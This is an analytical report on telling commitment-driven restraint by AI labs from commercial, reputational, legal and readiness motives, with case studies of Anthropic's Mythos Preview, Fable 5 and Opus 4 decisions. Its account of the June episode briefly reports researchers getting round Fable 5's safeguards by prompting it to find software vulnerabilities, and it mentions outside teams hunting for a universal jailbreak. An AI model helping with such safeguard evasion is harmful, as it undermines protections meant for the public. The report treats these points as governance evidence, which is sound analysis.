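# Did a commitment cause it? How to tell principled restraint by AI labs from commercial, reputational, legal and readiness motives

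## What it means for a commitment to hold a lab back, and what else can

Companies that build large AI systems sometimes withhold a finished model, turn a customer away, stop a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) or keep a research result to themselves. They often attribute these decisions to safety or to a principle they had already published. Most of the cases involve OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All three have written rules about what they will and will not do, but competitors, lawyers, a limited supply of chips and product delays can also hold a model back.

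In this report, restraint means that a lab delays or forgoes something it could have done, such as a release, sale, training run or publication. A commitment is a rule or principle the lab stated before the decision, in a charter, safety policy, usage policy or public pledge. Restraint is commitment-driven if, without the commitment, it would not have happened or would have taken a different form. A rival explanation is a motive other than the commitment that could have produced the same restraint by itself.

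Under these definitions, a lab can hold back out of honest concern about safety and still not show commitment-driven restraint, because it had no rule covering the situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists situations in which the company must delay a model, and adds that it may also act cautiously in others. A pause in one of those other situations might be admirable, but an observer would learn about the judgement of the people in charge at the time and little about the force of the policy.

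The difference matters for prediction because restraint caused by a circumstance ends when the circumstance does, for example when engineers fix the product, chips arrive or a scandal fades. Investors have had reason to care since Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and warned in the filing that safety assessments may lead it to delay releases, restrict access or withhold a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether safety assessments would still have that authority after a missed revenue target, and imagines a launch date with customers waiting and computing capacity already reserved. Anthropic's past delays would help answer that question only if some of them came when revenue was at stake.

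### The promises

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is best known for a promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also said that safety and security concerns would reduce how much research it published.

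Also in 2018, Google presented its AI Principles as "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It named four kinds of application it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It kept the right to work with armed forces on other things, such as cybersecurity and training.

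Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dates from September 2023 and sets the safeguards a model must have according to its abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* gives the plainest wording of the original promise, which was to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The version in force since July 2026 is narrower. It obliges Anthropic to delay if the company has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic must match them before going ahead. A separate usage policy governs what customers may do with Anthropic's models, and it is the relevant text when the company refuses a sale.

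OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, like the RSP, sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for such frameworks because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of the RSP. But the British government was urging the whole industry to adopt such policies at about the same time, which could also explain why the labs did so.

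Labs can rewrite all of these texts, and have done so. *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles in April 2026, without a step-aside clause. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the pledge was over, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, arguing in part that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. Restraint that comes from a commitment therefore lasts only until the lab satisfies the rule or changes it.

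Why a lab adopted a rule is a separate question from what effect the rule later has. Google wrote its principles after a row over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's technology to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work and dozens had resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). This history doesn't show that anything Google later refused under the principles was public relations. A rule that managers adopt to calm a staff revolt can still stop a contract three years later, when the revolt is over and nobody outside is watching, so the question is whether it did.

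### Necessary, sufficient, contributory

"The commitment caused the delay" can mean several things, which an invented case helps to separate. Suppose a lab called Tern has trained a model, T4, and plans to release it on 1 April. A year earlier, Tern published a rule that it would not release a model until an outside team had spent thirty days trying and failing to get instructions for making a nerve agent out of it. Tern releases T4 on 1 June and truthfully says it delayed the release to complete the tests its policy requires.

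The rule was necessary for the delay if T4 would otherwise have been released on 1 April. The servers were ready, customers had signed, and only the unfinished test was holding up the release, so without the rule Tern would not have delayed T4.

The rule was sufficient if Tern would have obeyed it even with every other consideration pushing for release. A rule can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a fire at Tern's data centre had left it without the chips to serve T4 until June. Tern would have obeyed the rule, but it would have had to wait even without it.

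Calling the rule merely contributory is a weaker claim. Suppose Tern's chief executive will delay a release only when she has at least two good reasons, and this time she has three: the rule, a speech feature that garbles names, and an anxious letter from the company's lawyers. She would still delay T4 without the rule, because the other two reasons are enough, but she would ship it in April if the rule were her only reason. The rule contributed to her decision but was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

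A commitment can be necessary for one delay but too weak to cause another on its own. Suppose she had only two reasons to delay, the rule and the lawyers' letter, and neither would have moved her alone. The rule was then necessary, so the delay counts as commitment-driven. But if the lawyers send no letter about the next model, it is released on time and untested.

Two causes can also each account for part of a delay. If the fire had kept T4 off the market until 1 May and the outside test until 1 June, the fire would account for April and the commitment for May. The definition includes the words "or not in that form" because a commitment may change how long a lab waits, which customers get access, or which safeguards it adds, without being the reason the lab waited at all. Anthropic makes a claim of this sort for the RSP, which it calls an internal "forcing function". It says it developed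 better classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to comply with the policy's standard for chemical and biological risks. The claim comes from Anthropic's own post defending a revision of the same policy.

### The same-decision test

In the case where Tern's data centre burnt, its act was overdetermined, meaning it had two or more causes, each sufficient alone. Such acts are hard to judge because every participant can truthfully say that the commitment would have been reason enough.

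American courts face the same difficulty when an employer had both a lawful and an unlawful reason for getting rid of someone. The standard case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle was an untenured schoolteacher in Ohio. From early 1970 he argued with cafeteria staff, swore at students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. He also got into a quarrel with a colleague, who slapped him. In February 1971 he passed on a principal's memorandum about teachers' dress to a radio station, which reported it. About a month later the school board followed the superintendent's recommendation not to rehire him. When Doyle asked why, the superintendent cited a lack of tact and gave two examples, the radio call and the gesture.

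The trial court held that the First Amendment protected the call and that the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, which it considered enough to give Doyle his job back with lost pay. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed that this was enough. The justices reasoned that the trial court's rule could leave an employee better off for having made the call than if he had done nothing, because a dramatic incident is bound to be on the minds of the people deciding. They held that Doyle first had to show that the call was a motivating factor. The board then had to be given a chance to show that it would, more likely than not, have made the same decision without the call. Middle Tennessee State University's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* calls this the "same-decision defense". The justices did not decide whether the board could show this, and sent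 the case back.

The test also works well for AI labs. The commitment corresponds to the radio call and the restraint to the refusal to rehire, so the question is whether the lab would have made the same decision without the commitment. The standard of proof, more likely than not, suits a field where nobody will have certainty. The Court's objection to "substantial part" applies too. At any lab with a safety policy, the policy comes up at every release meeting, if only because it requires paperwork. Minutes that mention it show that it came up, but not that it changed the decision. A policy may also only make managers more confident in a delay they had already chosen, as the call may have done for the school board.

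The burden of proof does not carry over as well. Once Doyle had shown that the call mattered, the school board had to prove its alternative story. Under the same rule, a lab would only have to show that its policy played some part, and sceptics would then have to prove that the product was broken or the chips were missing. But the lab wants the credit and holds the records that would settle the matter. It seems fairer to borrow the courts' question and leave the burden with whoever claims that the commitment made the difference.

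Failing the same-decision test doesn't prove bad faith. In the version with the fire, Tern would have waited anyway, so the commitment didn't cause the delay, even though Tern meant to keep its word. We therefore learn almost nothing from this episode about whether Tern keeps its promises when they hurt. That would take a case where the other reasons to wait were missing. The closest substitute is usually counterfactual conduct, which is what the lab, or a similar lab, did in comparable circumstances without the commitment.

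### Five rivals

The most common reason other than a commitment for a lab to hold back a release is that the product isn't ready. Models come out of training weaker than hoped, and software runs late. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described this kind of trouble at Google DeepMind in August 2026. If a lab in that position said it was delaying for extra safety testing, outsiders would find the claim hard to contradict, especially since the lab would probably be doing some.

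A lab has a readiness motive for holding back a product when the product does not yet work well enough, or when the lab lacks the computing power to serve it to enough users. The chips used to serve customers could often train the next model instead, so labs ration them. One of Fortune's interviewees said that when something at Google underperforms badly, the company usually responds with a reorganisation and a "reallocation of compute". From outside, a release limited to a few trusted customers for safety looks much like one limited by a shortage of chips.

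Commercial secrecy can produce restraint that resembles caution about dangerous knowledge. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report rested on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) has the telling details: a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and a researcher who could not imagine the lab now giving away the transformer papers, the work on which today's language models rest. OpenAI's Charter had forecast less publishing on grounds of safety and security, and a lab could describe DeepMind's embargo in the same words. The fixed term counts against that reading. A commercial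 lead loses its value in a matter of months, whereas a recipe for a weapon is as dangerous after half a year as before. (A flaw in software is an exception, since its owners can repair it in the meantime.)

Concern for its reputation can lead a lab to hold work back, either to avoid embarrassment or to gain publicity. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers described the lab holding back work in which Google's own models did worse, which suggests some fear of embarrassment. Declaring a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is, though critics can make too much of this. Altman now calls OpenAI's early worry about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 language model, "misplaced", but the worry could still have been sincere.

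Reputation also overlaps with commitment. A lab may keep a promise only because breaking it publicly would be humiliating. The commitment still caused that restraint, because without the promise there would have been no such humiliation to avoid. Reputation is a rival explanation only where the lab would have faced the embarrassment, or earned the good press, without promising anything.

Legal and government pressure is easiest to identify when a company openly names it as the reason for holding back. In July 2024 Meta told Axios' *Scoop* (2024) that it would not release its coming multimodal model (one that handles images or sound as well as text) in the European Union, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Apple had made a similar announcement the month before. The Decoder explains that Meta's dispute was with data protection authorities, who barred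 it from training on European customers' data without their explicit consent. A text-only Llama 3 model was still due to reach Europe that same month. Meta did not claim to be acting on principle, so the case is a useful example of restraint under legal pressure. The restraint applied only in the EU, covered one product but not another, and would end when regulators gave way or clarified their position. It may also have been partly a bargaining move, since withholding a product from Europeans puts pressure on their regulators.

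Real episodes tend to have several competing explanations. In March 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* records two postponements. In June the reason given was an unexpected technical breakthrough that needed more time. In July, a week before the planned launch, it was further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and no new date was set. In BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, Altman argued that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. Fortune had a headline about the model's release by 6 August, so the indefinite delay lasted less than four weeks.

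These facts fit a delay for safety testing, but they also fit a delay to improve the model. OpenAI itself attributed the June delay to readiness, and the July delay of the same product came a month later. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to get the model right, because Chinese firms such as DeepSeek were leading in open models. Phillips describes the delay in that context in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*. The announcement also promoted the model. OpenAI's Aidan Clark called it "phenomenal" before its release, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The point about weights supports the safety explanation. It is true, and it applies to this product but not to a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers and can switch off, so it explains why this launch might get an extra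 check. But Altman cited no rule, so the July delay could have been entirely sincere caution without being driven by a commitment.

### What each explanation predicts

A piece of evidence favours the commitment as the explanation only if the rival explanations make that evidence less likely. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this comparison, which is most useful when weighing a whole case. Tern's public statement doesn't favour the commitment, because Tern would have issued it whether its servers were ready or disabled by a fire. An email of 20 March does favour it. In that email, the head of sales begs for an exemption because customers are waiting and the servers stand idle. Nobody would have had reason to write it if a fire or a faulty speech feature had been the real obstacle.

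The table sets out what to expect under each explanation if it were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Timing | Internal records | Costs | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Starts when the rule's trigger occurs, even if the launch is ready | Staff cite the rule before the decision; some ask for exceptions | The lab forgoes sales or a lead it could have had | The lab meets the rule's condition, or amends the rule |
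| Unfinished product | Follows poor test scores or missed deadlines | Bug lists; engineers asking for time | Small, since a weak product would have sold badly | The product works |
| Shortage of computing power | Coincides with heavy demand or a large training run | Capacity plans; disputes over who gets chips | Small, since the lab could not have served the customers | New chips arrive, or demand drops |
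| Secrecy or commercial advantage | Follows a competitor's gain, or a discovery competitors could use | Talk of competitors; product managers approving papers | Negative: the lab profits by holding back | The advantage lapses, or a competitor publishes first |
| Reputation | Clusters around scandals, or around moments of press attention | Communications staff in the lead; draft headlines | Small beside the embarrassment avoided or the publicity won | Attention moves on, or holding back starts to look worse than release |
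| Legal or government pressure | Tracks a law, a lawsuit or an official demand | Advice from counsel | Lost sales, often in one country, set against a likely penalty | A court rules, or officials relent or clarify |

The timing column often fails to separate the commitment from an unfinished product as the reason for holding back, because labs run safety and quality tests in the same few weeks before a launch, and poor results from both appear together. The cost column is more useful, since most of the rival explanations imply that holding back was cheap or even profitable. A costly signal relies on the same idea, as it is an act too expensive for a lab without the intention it claims. Legal pressure is the exception, because a firm may give up a great deal of money to avoid a larger fine.

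The last column distinguishes best between the explanations, but the observer has to wait for the evidence, and the test works only if the circumstances change one at a time. If Tern's new chips arrive in the same week that the outside team finishes, either the chips or the rule could explain the release that follows. If Tern releases T4 when the chips arrive, while the outside team is on day twelve of thirty, the rule had not been holding Tern back.

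## Establishing what was withheld and whether any commitment required it

An observer can compare these explanations only after settling what the lab held back and which of its rules, if any, applied. News coverage is often imprecise about both. "Anthropic refused to release its model" could mean that nobody outside the company can use it, that fifty organisations can, or that anyone can use it with some abilities switched off. The rule people associate with the company may cover a different danger, or may have been worded differently when the company made its decision.

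It helps to write out a short record of the episode before thinking about motives:

1. What did the lab hold back: a whole model, some of its abilities, a sale, a training run, a paper?
2. Whom did it refuse, and who got access anyway?
3. When did the restraint begin and end, and what had changed by the end?
4. Who made the decision?
5. Which of the lab's commitments were in force that day, and in which version?
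6. Did the text require the act, permit it, or leave the situation unmentioned?

A case doesn't count as restraint in the sense used here if a government ordered the act, because the lab had no lawful alternative. The version of the lab's rules in force at the time also matters, because labs revise their rules often. Anthropic lists eight versions of its RSP up to May 2026, four of them dated between late February and late May of that year. Someone who judges an April decision by the May text may blame the company for breaking a rule it had not yet written, or credit it with obeying one.

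### Required, permitted or silent

A text required an act if doing the opposite would have broken the rule as written. Tern's rule required the lab to hold T4 back, because releasing the model before the outside team had spent its thirty days would clearly have broken the rule. A text permitted the act if it mentions acts of this kind and leaves them to the lab's discretion. It is silent if it doesn't deal with the situation.

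Only a rule that required the act can have forced it, and the fire at Tern's data centre shows that even such a rule may have made no difference. A permission fails the same-decision test almost automatically. Strike the sentence from the policy and the managers could still do exactly what they did, since companies don't need their own permission to be careful. (A permission can matter when something else stands in the way. Executives who fear that shareholders will sue over a lost launch may be bolder if they can point to a clause.)

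Labs have ordinary reasons to be more cautious than their rules require. Policy drafters cannot foresee every danger, and executives who meet a new one may be frightened by it, worry about liability, or prefer to decide for themselves. In version 3.1 of its RSP, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic stated more plainly that the policy allows such caution.

A commitment that only permitted the withholding, or did not address it, may still have worked in a weaker sense, by contributing to the decision. The policy may have funded the tests that revealed the danger or the staff who argued for caution. A claim of contribution needs its own evidence, such as a record that the testing team existed because of the policy.

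### The record for Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes who got access instead. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than forty others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic's stated reason for limiting access was the model's skill at hacking. It wrote that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

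Anthropic withheld the model from ordinary customers, but its own staff had used an early version since 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Their access followed a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic had never imposed such a review before, so this was a second, much smaller restraint. The partners' terms limited them to using the model for cybersecurity.

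The restraint lasted nine weeks if the thing withheld was a model as powerful as Mythos Preview, but it continues if the thing withheld was the ability to hack without safeguards. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Only vetted partners received Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a later version, still restricts it to vetted organisations, while Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers the guarded counterpart to ordinary subscribers.

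Anthropic made the decision about access itself but has not named the people responsible. The RSP gives a Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on how a new model changes the company's analysis of catastrophic risk, but Anthropic does not attribute the access decision to that officer. It wrote in the system card that "we decided", and gave the cyber findings as the basis.

Version 3.1 was in force, having replaced 3.0 five days earlier with what Anthropic called minor changes. (An observer interested in internal use would have a harder time. Staff received the model on 24 February, the very day on which version 3.0 replaced version 2.2.) In version 3.0, Anthropic set out four capabilities that call for stronger protections:

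- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- helping better-equipped groups to make new ones, far deadlier than past catastrophes
- having the access and skill to sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on the model
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, above all research on AI

None of the four concerns breaking into computers.

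Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Companies have an incentive to credit their safety policies, so this unprompted denial is more believable than a claim of credit would have been. The denial may also have been useful to Anthropic, because crediting the policy could have led customers and critics to expect it to withhold every later model that hacks as well as this one.

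The card's risk findings are also enough to run the opposite-act test without the footnote. Anthropic judged that its existing protections kept the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low, and that the risk from new ones would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It judged the risk from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, to be very low but higher than for earlier models. It also concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. On those findings, Anthropic could have put Mythos Preview on sale on 7 April without breaching the RSP.

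One of these findings depended on how Anthropic read its own threshold. Anthropic conceded in the card that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview, like many other models, already gave significant help to groups trying to make new weapons, because it made them more productive in general. It applied the threshold's intended meaning instead and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in version 3.3 on 26 May. The literal reading would not have required withholding the model, because Anthropic's plan for a model past that threshold was to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use.

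The RSP did, however, require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its risk analysis, as it does whenever Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than the last one it assessed. The system card contains such a discussion, but *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that Anthropic missed the deadline in the policy's timing rules. Whether it did depends on when Anthropic first deployed the model to outsiders, and Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using it for several weeks. If the argument is right, Anthropic missed a deadline in its own policy while holding back a model that no rule required it to hold back.

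### Two readings of the footnote

People who already distrusted the RSP can take the footnote as proof that the policy failed to govern the decision that mattered, and they have a good textual argument. For the RSP, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the most severe harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It warned in April that the spread of hacking abilities like those of Mythos Preview could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. If Anthropic believed that, the danger was at least close to what the policy exists to manage, yet the policy had no threshold for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had expected the February rewrite to have some influence on the company's choices, but saw flexibility as its fundamental design principle. Mythos Preview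 fits that description well, because executives made the largest access decision of the spring on their own judgement.

The other reading is that the policy covers certain risks, this was a different one, and Anthropic made a separate judgement about it. Anthropic had written in the RSP that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it cares about and that other documents cover the rest. On this view, the footnote is only careful record-keeping and doesn't show that the policy failed, just as closing a building during a flood doesn't show that its fire code failed.

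On both readings, as far as the evidence goes, Anthropic would still have withheld Mythos Preview without the RSP. The readings differ on what to expect next time, when the executives may be different or a competitor may be close behind. The best evidence on that point is what Anthropic did with the policy afterwards. If it saw the missing cyber threshold as a gap, it had early opportunities to fill it in the versions of 29 April and 26 May. According to Anthropic's notes, the April changes concerned outside review and briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The May changes concerned the threshold for new weapons, the procedure for updating risk assessments between reports, and terminology. Neither note mentions hacking. The caution Anthropic showed in April therefore remained discretionary, apparently by choice, which favours the sceptical reading as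 a guide to the future even if the bookkeeping reading is fair about the past.

The footnote rules out only the RSP. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy regulators, which treats as catastrophic a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. A tool for mass hacking could plausibly pose such a risk. But Anthropic does not cite that framework in explaining its release decision, so the framework's role is only a possibility to check.

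The announcement may also have created a commitment of its own. Anthropic said on 7 April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less risky model. A commitment made alongside the decision could not have caused it, but it could have affected the following nine weeks, since any early release would have contradicted a public statement. The effect was probably modest, because the statement gave only a goal and a need, with no date or test for success.

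### Rival explanations for April

Ruling out the RSP as the cause leaves open whether caution was the real reason. Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model "largely" because of its cyber abilities, which allows for other reasons.

The Financial Times reported a shortage of computing power as a reason for the limited release, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied it. Like Tern's public statement, the denial is weak evidence, since he had reason to issue it whether or not it was true. Anthropic's prices and launch terms are better evidence. It charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text by which labs bill) and $125 per million output tokens. When it released Fable 5 in June, it charged less than half that. The high price in April is consistent with a model that was expensive to serve. Anthropic was also openly short of computing power in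 June, when it included Fable 5 in subscriptions only until 22 June and said it would restore the model to them once it had enough capacity.

But the June launch also shows how Anthropic behaves when computing power is the constraint. It sold Fable 5 by the token to anyone who would pay and rationed usage for flat-rate subscribers. Even if computing power was short in April, Anthropic could have done the same with Mythos Preview, at $25 and $125 or higher. Instead it chose customers by whether they maintained important software and told them what they could use the model for. A shortage doesn't explain that choice, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free usage. At most, a shortage might by itself have kept the model out of subscriptions for a while and meant that Anthropic gave up less by declining to serve a mass market. Anthropic's capacity plans for April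 would show how much a shortage mattered, but they are not public.

Critics also accused Anthropic of seeking publicity, as they had accused OpenAI over GPT-2. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on Anthropic's habit of describing its product as a munition: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, had instead accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Anthropic did have reasons to want attention. It confidentially filed for a stock market listing in early June, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

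The hacking claims seem to have held up when outsiders used the model, which suggests the danger was not only advertising. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the roughly fifty initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. These are Anthropic's own figures, but they concern other firms' software, and those firms could have contradicted them. Publicity may still have been a motive, because a true claim can also be good advertising, but it isn't needed to explain the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic could also have had most of the attention by publishing the vulnerabilities and selling the model, although exclusivity surely added some.

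Government pressure is another possible explanation. Anthropic mentioned continuing discussions with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. Relations were bad at the time, as the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in early March after a quarrel over contract terms. A programme to defend critical American software could only improve them. But no order or request to limit Mythos Preview in April is publicly known, and Anthropic showed in June that it would publicise an order it disliked.

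### The release of Fable 5

Restraint that waits for safeguards should end when the safeguards are ready, and Anthropic says this is what happened. Fable 5 came with classifiers that screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's system. When a classifier is triggered, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had also invited outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and they had found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The British government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

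Some of this is hard to explain as only a shortage or a publicity stunt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were holding up the launch. Anthropic also accepted defences that annoyed paying customers. It sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model and required business customers to let it keep their data for thirty days.

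Against this, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic went from saying no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version in under three months. Nine weeks is short if the problem was as hard as Anthropic had suggested, and the company said it chose overly broad safeguards in order to release sooner. By June the safeguards were better, the model was cheaper, and the company was preparing to go public, so the end of the restraint does not clearly show what motivated it. The staffing decision is the strongest single piece of evidence, and it supports sincere caution. It is not evidence that the RSP caused the restraint, since the RSP still had no threshold for hacking.

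Anthropic called the new classifiers an extension of those it already ran. The older ones grew out of the RSP's requirements on chemical and biological weapons. The policy may therefore have helped end this restraint sooner by supplying the tools that made a release defensible.

### The 18 days in June

Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its most powerful public model, over a security flaw three days after launch. Based on the record, the shutdown should not be counted as a principled act, though it could look like one to someone who knew only these facts.

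On 12 June, the US government issued Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed. The government had learned that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

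This restraint was not voluntary, so it isn't evidence about Anthropic's commitments either way. The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig noted that it did this instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Strictly speaking, the wider shutdown was the company's choice. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, which makes the wider shutdown a matter of compliance, not a safety judgement.

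The order also makes later events harder to interpret. Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited commitments of this kind when it lifted the controls, and reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic did not deliver. Legal pressure could therefore explain caution about these models from July onwards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. From outside, that release would have looked much like Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started without any known government order.

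### When the text did prescribe the act: Claude Opus 4

The RSP is a much more plausible cause of the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Older versions of the policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied them to capability thresholds. A model that reached certain thresholds needed ASL-3 protection, which consisted of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model.

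Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protection for Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Seven months earlier, in October 2024, it had published a description of the deployment safeguards it was building for such a model. They included controls on who gets which kind of access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past use, and rapid repair after jailbreaks. Anthropic called that description non-binding, but its policy did require it to reach the ASL-3 standard. Because the policy had named the standard in advance, it is at least plausible that the commitment shaped the protections Anthropic put in place.

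Anthropic released Opus 4 to customers and withheld only its answers to a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Although Anthropic held back far less than it did with Mythos Preview, this restraint is much more closely tied to the text of the commitment.

The October 2024 plan is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the RSP acted as a forcing function. The strongest evidence that the policy did not make the difference comes from Fable 5. Anthropic built extensive safeguards against hacking in 2026 although no threshold in its policy required them, so it might have built classifiers for biological weapons in 2025 without a rule. The comparison is limited, however, because by 2026 the company already had working classifiers to extend and a frightening result to respond to. In 2025 it had to build the first set for a model whose danger it could not establish, and a prior promise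 seems most likely to change a decision in that situation.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote defining which thieves the standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to protect the model from, for example, a skilled engineer with legitimate access who decided to steal it on his own. Anthropic logged the change publicly and called it minor.

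Press reports of a narrowing were therefore correct. Anthropic's reason for it is harder to establish. Perhaps the company could not meet the old wording in time and chose to edit it rather than delay the launch. Perhaps the drafters realized, while preparing to apply the standard for the first time, that they had promised something they never intended. In either case someone at Anthropic cared about complying, since a company that ignored its policy would have had no reason to change the footnote. But the opposite-act test gives different results before and after the change. If Anthropic could not yet stop that engineer, launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 would have fallen short of the standard on 13 May and met it on 14 May.

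## Reading documents written at the time

The text of a rule shows what a lab had to do, but not why the people in charge did it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the edited footnote on insiders whether the drafters were avoiding a delay or correcting a mistake. Their messages to each other from May 2025 might show which.

A contemporaneous document is a record made when the lab took its decision, before anyone knew how it would turn out or how the public would receive it. Some of these records are much more useful than others, because people take more care with readers who have to act on what they write, or who can punish a lie, than with readers they hope to impress. The table ranks the common kinds of record, including some made long afterwards, by how much they usually reveal about a lab's motives.

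| Kind of record, best first | Intended reader | What the writer stood to gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages and minutes that come out in a lawsuit | Colleagues, directors, donors | A decision, a won argument, sometimes money | Lawyers choose which ones to show |
| Leaked internal studies | Managers with a decision to make | Little from a false result | The source and the reporter choose the extracts |
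| Sworn testimony and securities filings | Courts, investors, regulators | A won case, or a successful share sale without later lawsuits | Witnesses forget, and lawyers draft filings to limit liability |
| Launch announcements | Customers, journalists, possible recruits | Sales, reputation, staff | The lab gives the reason that sounds best |
| Later interviews and memoirs | The general public | A good name, or support for the speaker's current business | The speaker knows how things turned out |

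Private messages carry the most weight because their writers usually need something done, which gives them a reason to be accurate. An engineer who tells her manager that a model is dangerous, when the real problem is that it is slow, will get the wrong help. Meeting minutes tend to be more guarded because the person taking them may expect lawyers to read them.

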